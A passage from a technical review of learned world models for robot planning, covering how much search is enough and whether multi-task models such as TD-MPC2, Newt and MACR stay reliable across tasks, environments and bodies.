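| TwoRoom, goal 100 steps away | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Reacher, loose tolerance | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| Reacher, tight tolerance | 80.3% | 95.3% |
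| Cube, goal 25 steps away | 80.0% | 92.7% |
| Cube, goal 100 steps away | 77.7% | 85.3% |

(A robot that does nothing already succeeds in 56% of the nearer Cube tests and 45% of the farther ones.)

RP1 planned 13 times as fast as CEM when one planner ran alone on the graphics card, and 67 times as fast when 50 planners shared it. The speed-up is smaller than the thousandfold cut in rollouts because a graphics card can evaluate many CEM candidates at once. More than eight refinement steps brought no noticeable improvement.

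RP1 moves much of the search into training. It must be retrained for each world model and goal distance, and it can learn to exploit the world model's errors, as a policy can.

Chen compared the small network with LePlanner, a much larger learned planner from another group, on 16 PushT scenes. LePlanner solved all 16 with 5.7 seconds of planning in total, while Chen's network solved 8 with 59 seconds. The planners differ in size, training data and objective, and Chen couldn't rule out that the scenes were in the released models' training data. Still, the number of updates was not the only thing limiting the small network.

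### Finding a sufficient budget

Many planners use the same budget for every task. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SufficientPlan, which chooses a budget for each pairing of model and task. For CEM, it starts with 300 sequences and works upwards, comparing each budget with the full 9,000 on the same episodes. It accepts the first budget that, with at least 95% probability, lowers the success rate by no more than 2 percentage points. The robot then uses that budget on new episodes.

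Across 16 pairings of a model with a task, the chosen budgets averaged 30% of the full search and ranged from 3.3% to 80%. With LeWorldModel, the budgets were 13% on Cube, 30% on TwoRoom, 50% on PushT and 80% on Reacher. On all four tasks, its success rate on new episodes was at least as high as with the full search. In 14 of the 16 pairings, the success rate was no more than 2 points below that of the full search. In the other two, both on PushT, it fell from 95% to 89% with one model and from 82% to 79% with another.

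INTACT, a model with a learned policy that suggests where CEM should start, provides better evidence than Chen's that more search can make plans worse. On Reacher, it succeeded in 100% of new episodes after one round of search and in 85% after thirty. With 100 episodes, that difference is too large to be chance. The policy's actions were probably already good, and the later rounds may have moved the plan away from them towards lower predicted costs. Li and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

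They also found a way to speed up the search without this risk. The camera image and the goal stay the same during a search, so the planner can encode them once instead of in every round. This made a 30-round search up to 2.45 times as fast without changing the chosen actions.

### More computation for each predicted step

A planner can also use extra computation to refine the predictions themselves. *DeepJEPA* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that can revise each predicted latent state up to four times before moving to the next step. A small extra output determines whether another revision is worthwhile.

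They proved that many revisions can't affect CEM. Suppose the planner keeps the 30 best candidates, and the 30th has a predicted cost of 4.0 and the 31st has 4.2. If revision changes every cost by less than half that gap (0.1), the planner keeps the same 30 candidates, so the next round of search is identical.

Jin and colleagues tested the model on Reacher, on Cube tasks with one, two or three cubes, and on a difficult version of PushT. The success rates come from 150 episodes each:

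| Task | One pass | Always four | Adaptive | Average passes when adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 84.0% | 82.7% | 85.3% | 1.03 |
| One cube | 79.3% | 78.0% | 79.3% | 1.00 |
| Two cubes | 72.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 1.26 |
| Three cubes | 74.0% | 74.0% | 77.3% | 1.22 |
| PushT | 10.7% | 9.8% | 11.6% | 1.02 |

Using four passes every time never helped. The adaptive version used its extra passes where prediction is hard. On PushT, it revised about 1% of predictions just before the pusher touched the block and 9% at the moment of contact.

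The gains over the best fixed number of passes are only 0 to 3.3 points, and the largest amounts to five episodes out of 150. Jin and colleagues also tried several thresholds for continuing and reported the one with the highest success rate on the test episodes. That choice is also subject to the optimizer's curse, so the real gains are probably smaller.

### When more search should help

More search helps most when good plans are rare among the candidates, but not too rare. If one sampled plan in 1,000 works, 300 samples include a working plan 26% of the time and 3,000 include one 95% of the time. If only one in a million works, 3,000 samples will almost never include one, and the planner needs a better way to propose actions.

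A few candidates are enough if good plans are common. When Alrasheed and colleagues had a trained robot policy propose them, success peaked at sixteen candidates. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) reports that in a very large version of PointMaze, where good plans are harder to find, LeWorldModel's success rose from 54% with 300 candidates per round to 74% with more, then levelled off. Extra candidates didn't solve the problem in a maze of the same scale with a simulated ant, which has many more joints to control.

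The goal cost also has to be informative. When You et al. gave CEM four times as many candidates but kept a misleading latent distance as that cost, the success rate hardly rose.

For more search to help, the model has to rank the plans that the search reaches well, and these may be very different from the recorded ones. Predicted cost tends to fall as the search continues, whether or not the plans are improving, so it can't show whether the model ranks them well. Testing closed-loop success at several search budgets can show where extra search stops helping.

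## Whether planning stays reliable across many tasks and environments

Most of the planners described so far used a world model trained for a single environment. A warehouse robot would need one model for many tasks, including some missing from its training data. For example, the block-pushing robot might have to push the block to a new corner, work on a more slippery table or use a gripper instead of its pusher. A model can work well after one of these changes and fail completely after another.

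### Four different tests

Researchers test the breadth of a world model in at least four ways, and a good result in one is weak evidence about the others.

| Test | Example with the block | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| More training tasks | One model learns 80 tasks, and the test uses the same 80 | Enough capacity to learn every task without spoiling others |
| New goal, same environment | The block has to go to another corner | A goal cost or reward predictor that works for the new goal |
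| New dynamics or layout | The table is slippery, or a barrier stands in the way | Correct predictions in situations unlike the training data |
| New body or action space | A seven-jointed arm replaces the pusher | Knowledge of what the new actions do |

A single experiment can combine several of these changes. For example, a new Meta-World task may have both a new goal and an object that moves in an unfamiliar way, while the robot arm stays the same. TD-MPC2 has controlled many simulated bodies with one model, but it had training data from all of them, so this result doesn't show that it can control a new one.

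### Averages and worst tasks

A planner is reliable across tasks only if it succeeds often at each of them. Researchers usually report the average success rate, which can be high even when the planner always fails at one task. A robot that always succeeds at nine tasks and never at a tenth has the same 90% average as a robot that succeeds nine times out of ten at all ten tasks.

The score on the worst task is more informative than the average score, but chance affects it more. Suppose a robot's true success rate is 90% on each of 80 tasks, and researchers run 20 episodes per task. There is about a 60% chance that at least one task will show 14 successes or fewer and so look harder for the robot than the others. The researchers would have to test that task again on new episodes to find out whether it is. Small tests can also hide weaknesses. A task with a true success rate of 86% still has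 about a 5% chance of showing 20 successes out of 20.

### How one model serves many tasks

A shared model needs an input that identifies the task. Hansen and colleagues gave TD-MPC2 a task embedding, a list of numbers e that goes into every part of the model. For an observation s and an action a,

z = h(s, e), ẑ′ = d(z, a, e) and r̂ = R(z, a, e),

where h is the encoder, d predicts the next latent state and R predicts the reward. The value function and the policy also take e as an input. All tasks therefore share one latent space and one set of weights, and training adjusts the embeddings along with the weights. Tasks with similar bodies and objects, such as opening and closing a door, ended up with similar embeddings. A shared aim, such as running, mattered less.

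Bodies also differ in how many numbers describe their states and actions, so TD-MPC2 pads the shorter lists with zeros. A model controlling both a humanoid with 21 action variables and a robot dog with 38 would add 17 zeros to each of the humanoid's actions. A mask then marks the padding so that the policy and planner ignore it. TD-MPC2 encourages exploration by giving its policy a bonus for varying its actions. Without the mask, the policy could get this bonus by varying the padding, which doesn't move the body.

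A new task has no learned embedding, so the user has to start from a similar task's embedding or from random numbers and then train further. Newt, the 200-task successor to TD-MPC2, uses written instructions instead. Each instruction describes the robot's body, its actions and the task, and a frozen language network turns the text into numbers. Hansen and colleagues point out that observations alone can't always identify the task. In RoboDesk, a set of desktop tasks, the robot receives the same kind of information whichever object it should move.

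Newt also uses a different discount factor for each task, because some episodes are much longer than others. Both agents predict rewards and values on a logarithmic scale, so that one network can handle tasks whose rewards differ greatly in size.

### How tasks interfere

When tasks share weights, one task can benefit from another's data, but the tasks can also interfere with each other. Obando-Ceron and colleagues point to conflicting objectives, gradients that point in different directions, and data that change with the mix of tasks.

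A small example shows how a conflict can arise. Suppose two tasks share two weights. The gradient of task A's loss is (1, 0), and the gradient of task B's loss is (−3, 1). Training adds the gradients to get (−2, 1) and takes a small step of size η in the opposite direction. To a first approximation, the losses change by

A: −η(1, 0)·(−2, 1) = +2η

B: −η(−3, 1)·(−2, 1) = −7η.

The total loss falls by 5η, but the model gets worse at task A. Training on the average loss can therefore improve average performance while making the model worse at a particular task. A larger network may have enough capacity to represent the tasks separately, which is one reason to expect model size to matter more when there are many tasks.

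### TD-MPC2 from 1 to 317 million parameters

Hansen and colleagues trained five sizes of TD-MPC2 on the same 80 tasks, all 50 from Meta-World and 30 from DeepMind Control. The data were 545 million transitions collected while training 240 single-task agents, with behaviour ranging from random to expert. The score averages Meta-World success rates and DeepMind Control returns, both on a 0 to 100 scale. Training time is for a single graphics card.

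| Parameters | Training time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.7 days | 16.0 |
| 5 million | 4.2 days | 49.5 |
| 19 million | 5.3 days | 57.1 |
| 48 million | 12 days | 68.0 |
| 317 million | 33 days | 70.6 |

Each increase in model size raised the score. Hansen and colleagues describe the score as rising roughly with the logarithm of model size and see no sign that it has stopped rising. The last increase gives some reason for doubt, because growing the model more than sixfold, from 48 to 317 million parameters, added only 2.6 points, while going from 19 to 48 million added 10.9.

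The encoder, dynamics, reward predictor, value function and policy are all parts of the same model, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from better prediction. The average score also doesn't show how the agent did on its worst tasks. An agent could average 70 with perfect scores on 56 tasks and zero on the other 24.

The 80-task agent was trained on data from every task it was tested on. To test transfer to new tasks, Hansen and colleagues trained a 19-million-parameter model on 70 tasks and then fine-tuned it separately on each of ten others. After 20,000 steps of fine-tuning (20 episodes in DeepMind Control or 100 in Meta-World), it scored about twice as high as an agent trained from scratch. They expect that using such a model on new tasks without further training will probably require several orders of magnitude more training tasks than are available.

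### Newt and its 200 tasks

Newt's training set is larger and more varied. It includes 49 Meta-World tasks, 36 tasks from the robot simulator ManiSkill3, 27 Atari games and 19 new arcade-style tasks, along with walking robots, mazes and classic control problems. Hansen and colleagues also supply 10 to 40 demonstrations per task from single-task TD-MPC2 agents, so a separate agent had to be trained for each task before the general agent could learn from its demonstrations.

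In Hansen and colleagues' tests, Newt had a higher average score than the other methods they trained on the whole set of tasks. It could also act for long stretches without new observations, which suggests that its predictions are useful over many steps in at least some tasks. The average score gives some domains much more weight than others. RoboDesk has six tasks, so an agent that failed all of them would lose at most 3 points out of 100, while Meta-World accounts for almost a quarter of the score.

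Hansen and colleagues set aside 20 tasks for testing and report that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning quickly adapts Newt to tasks and bodies outside its training set. In notes reproduced by AlphaNeural, the developers warn that the released models probably won't work reliably on unseen tasks without fine-tuning. Newt's ability to perform many tasks may not come from planning, since MR.Q, which does not plan, matched or outperformed it in most comparisons.

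### Reward and accuracy across 30 tasks

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested whether an agent that does well on many tasks needs an accurate model of all of them. They used a released 317-million-parameter TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 DeepMind Control tasks with 11 different bodies. For each task, they took 1,000 episodes from the model's training data and compared its predictions with the real latent states, using the same rollout score as in their CartPole tests.

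Across the 30 tasks, the rank correlation between reward and the rollout score after 30 steps was −0.11 (p = 0.56). On several tasks, including most of those with a two-legged walker, the agent earned almost the highest possible reward even though its rollout score was close to zero. Rollouts were less accurate for bodies with more state variables (rank correlation −0.53). The model received state variables instead of images, so errors in processing images can't explain the inaccuracy.

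The walker results extend the CartPole finding to other bodies. An agent that plans three steps ahead with a good value function may never need accurate predictions 30 steps ahead. But a user reusing this model for a new goal, without a suitable value function, would need them.

A more accurate model could still improve reward on each task, even if the correlation across tasks is near zero. All 30 points come from the same model, and the tasks differ in how hard they are to predict and to control. For example, a pendulum may be easy to predict and a walker hard, while the agent controls both well. With only 30 tasks, the result is also compatible with any true correlation from about −0.45 to 0.26.

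### Choosing among a robot policy's proposals

Alrasheed and colleagues tested planning on progressively less familiar tasks. They combined a world model with π₀, a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. After fine-tuning π₀ on Meta-World demonstrations, they had it propose eight action sequences at each step. The world model predicted five steps ahead for each sequence, and the robot carried out the start of the one whose predicted states came closest to a nearby subgoal. The robot then observed the result and repeated the process.

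Selection with the world model raised success from 65% to 77% across the 16 main tasks. The table separates the three tasks that were missing from the training data from the other 13. It also includes a planner that used the world model with CEM, without the policy.

| Tasks | Policy alone | Policy with world model | World model with CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 training tasks | 79% | 93% | 82% |
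| 3 held-out main tasks | 3% | 7% | – |
| 4 variants of training tasks | 25% | 49% | 99% |
| 4 tasks with new objects or motions | 2.5% | 6% | 10% |

The 77% average therefore combines excellent results on familiar tasks with almost complete failure on the held-out ones. Success on individual tasks ranged from 0 out of 20 for pulling a handle to 20 out of 20 for tasks such as closing a door. The largest gains came on training tasks the policy could already do some of the time. Success rose from 5 to 15 out of 20 in an assembly task, and from 4 to 12 in picking up and placing an object.

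Choosing among a policy's proposed actions can't help when all of them are bad. Alrasheed and colleagues also used the simulator instead of the world model to choose among the proposals, which removed prediction errors. On the three held-out main tasks, this succeeded in only 5 of 60 episodes, compared with 4 for the world model. Better prediction would have added almost nothing on these tasks, because the policy rarely proposed a useful action.

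On the variants, CEM succeeded in 99% of episodes with the same world model, so the model's predictions were good enough, and the policy's proposals were probably the main limit. When new observations came only every ten steps, the planner with CEM still succeeded more than 90% of the time, while the policy alone succeeded less than 30% of the time.

On tasks with new objects or motions, however, CEM succeeded only 10% of the time. CEM doesn't depend on the policy's proposals, so something else must have failed too, such as the predictions, the goal measure or the search, but the experiment doesn't show which. Some unfamiliar tasks may also be hard in themselves, because CEM with the simulator as its model succeeded 70% of the time on the three held-out main tasks, compared with 97% on the training tasks.

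All the planners that used the world model got their subgoals from an expert's successful run of the same episode, which a robot would seldom have on a new task. The policy on its own didn't receive these subgoals, so the table isn't a fair comparison of policies and planners.

Recorded demonstrations can help predict where planning will fail. For eight additional tasks, Alrasheed and colleagues measured how far ahead the model could rank an expert's actions above random ones. They predicted a success rate of at least 95% if the model could do this at any of the distances tested, and at most 30% if it could not. Seven of the eight predictions were right. An operator could use this check to identify an unsuitable task before the robot attempts it, provided someone has already demonstrated the task.

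### New layouts and gaps in the data

Planning has an advantage over a learned policy when only the layout changes. Suppose a robot has learned to reach a target through a door on the left, and someone moves the door to the right. The policy may still send the robot left, but a planner can find the new route if its model correctly predicts that the wall will block the robot and the door won't.

In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared planning in a latent world model with offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from fixed recordings. In their navigation tasks, planning transferred better to unseen layouts. Reinforcement learning without a model gained most from large amounts of high-quality data.

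Hamrick and colleagues' results in unfamiliar Minipacman mazes were less favourable to planning, but MuZero's search relied on policy and value networks trained on different mazes. A planner that uses a goal image doesn't depend on such networks, though it still needs a good measure of distance to the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, ignores walls, so it would be just as misleading after a door in the wall was moved as before.

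A change in layout may also take the model into parts of the environment that its data barely covered. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) argues that gaps in coverage are the main reason generated futures look convincing but differ from what would really happen. It describes a 350-million-parameter model trained on 427 hours of data from 210 tasks, and three signals that accurately predict where the model will fail.

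The same signals can direct the collection of new data. An agent earns a reward for visiting situations where the model is likely to be wrong, and the model then trains on the resulting data. This way, the model adapted to entirely new environments with as few as 50 recorded trajectories. That is promising for prediction, but a planner would still need a suitable way to score outcomes against the goal and a way to find good actions in the new environment.

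If coverage is the main problem, what the tasks contain matters more than how many there are. One task on a slippery table might improve coverage much more than another ten tasks with the same table and block. The software library *stable-worldmodel* (2026) makes this easier to investigate by letting researchers change an environment's visual and physical properties separately.

### Separate modules for different tasks

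One way to reduce interference is to give tasks some networks of their own. *Mixture-of-World Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a world model into shared and specialised parts. Groups of tasks share an image encoder and decoder, and several expert networks learn different kinds of dynamics. The task embedding determines which experts the model uses, and a final network common to all tasks combines their outputs.

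The method groups tasks based on the conflicts described earlier. After a short period of training, it compares the tasks' gradients and lets tasks with similar gradients share an encoder. It chooses experts for each task rather than at each time step, so each expert sees whole sequences instead of fragments.

The method also limits how much one task can dominate training. It divides each task's loss L by a learned number σ and adds ln(1 + σ). At the best value of σ, the task's scaled loss is

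L/σ = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/L)).

A task with a loss of 10 then contributes 0.92 and a task with a loss of 0.1 contributes 0.27, so a hundredfold difference in loss becomes a little more than a threefold difference in contribution.

A single agent trained this way on 26 Atari games averaged 110% of a human player's score. Twenty-six separate agents using STORM, a method that trains a policy inside a transformer world model, averaged 114% but took up twice as much storage. When Zhang and colleagues gave STORM task embeddings and trained it on all the games together, it failed to learn effectively. Its predictions were much less accurate, and even with extra image encoders it performed worse than the modular model.

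Adding experts improved the modular agent more than adding image encoders did. This suggests that predicting the games' different dynamics was harder than representing their images, although extra experts also made the model larger.

On 50 Meta-World tasks, the modular agent reached 74.5% success from images after 15 million steps. Zhang and colleagues compare this with 72.9% for MOORE, which has no world model and used state variables and 100 million steps. But the modular agent had 500 steps to finish each task and MOORE had 150, so the extra time could partly explain the modular agent's higher success rate. These results show that modules can make a shared model useful for training. They don't test whether a planner would benefit in the same way, because the agent learns its policy in imagination and doesn't search when it acts.

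### Adding tasks without losing old ones

Fine-tuning a model on new tasks often makes it worse at old ones. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention*, present MACR, a method for adding several tasks at once. They took TD-MPC2 models trained on 70 tasks and trained them on ten more, with 100,000 steps of new experience per task.

MACR first explores each new task at random and then chooses the old embeddings that fit best, one for predicting the dynamics and another for rewards, values and actions. When the robot had to lock a door, MACR used the dynamics embedding from a basketball task and the other embedding from a drawer-opening task.

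MACR then limits changes to the model in two ways. It keeps the best recorded trajectories from each old task and trains the new model to give the same outputs on them as the old model. It also writes each selected weight matrix as W ≈ UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions that the network already uses and Σ sets the strength of each. It freezes U and V and trains only a small matrix in place of Σ, so it mostly recombines what the model has learned.

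Shen and colleagues measured how much of the average score on the 70 old tasks remained after adaptation:

| Method | Average old score kept |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6% |
| Replaying old data | 42.0% |
| Penalising changes to important weights | 86.0% |
| MACR | 93.5% |

Penalising changes to important weights preserved most of the old performance but allowed little new learning. MACR did better on both, and it relied on matching the old model's outputs to keep old skills. When Shen and colleagues removed this matching, its score on the old tasks fell from 43 to 17 out of 100, while its score on the new ones fell only from 73 to 69.

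An agent that keeps 93.5% of its old average can still be unreliable. Its score of 43 out of 100 is low, and the average could hide a complete loss of ability on a few tasks. Across all 80 tasks, a model with 19 million parameters averaged 50, compared with 45 for one with 5 million.

The new tasks were also similar to the old ones. Several used a familiar body with a slightly different goal, such as running forwards instead of backwards. Even then, poor performance on old tasks limited performance on new ones. Hopping forwards with a one-legged robot remained difficult, and the original model had scored only 0.22 out of 1 at hopping backwards. MACR is good evidence that related tasks can be added to a model, but it hasn't shown that a model can learn to control an unfamiliar body this way.

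### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the number of environments while holding the amount of data, the model size and the planner fixed. Hansen and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 on sets of 30 and 80 tasks, but the smaller set had 345 million transitions and the larger had 545 million. The larger set also added a different kind of task, so a difference between the two scores could come from the number of tasks, the kind of task or the amount of data.

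*Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (2025) directly studies the effect of the number of tasks, using 160 control tasks. But its agent is a policy that learns from recorded sequences and has no world model to plan in. The Minipacman experiment varied the number of training mazes from 5 to 100, but every maze had the same rules and actions. STORM's failure on 26 games is also suggestive, though the experiment compares only two settings, one game and 26 games, and STORM doesn't plan when it acts.

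Comparing models trained on different numbers of tasks can hold fixed the total data or the data per task, but not both. If the total is 80 million recorded steps, a model of 10 tasks gets 8 million steps per task, while a model of 80 tasks gets 1 million. If the 80-task model does worse, the cause could be interference between tasks or the smaller amount of data for each task. Giving every task 1 million steps removes the difference in data per task, but the 80-task model then has eight times as much data in total.

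A convincing experiment would therefore include the same ten tasks in every training set and test every model on those ten and on the same new goals, layouts and bodies. Measuring prediction error and closed-loop success on each task would help show whether extra training tasks affect planning by changing the model's accuracy or in some other way.
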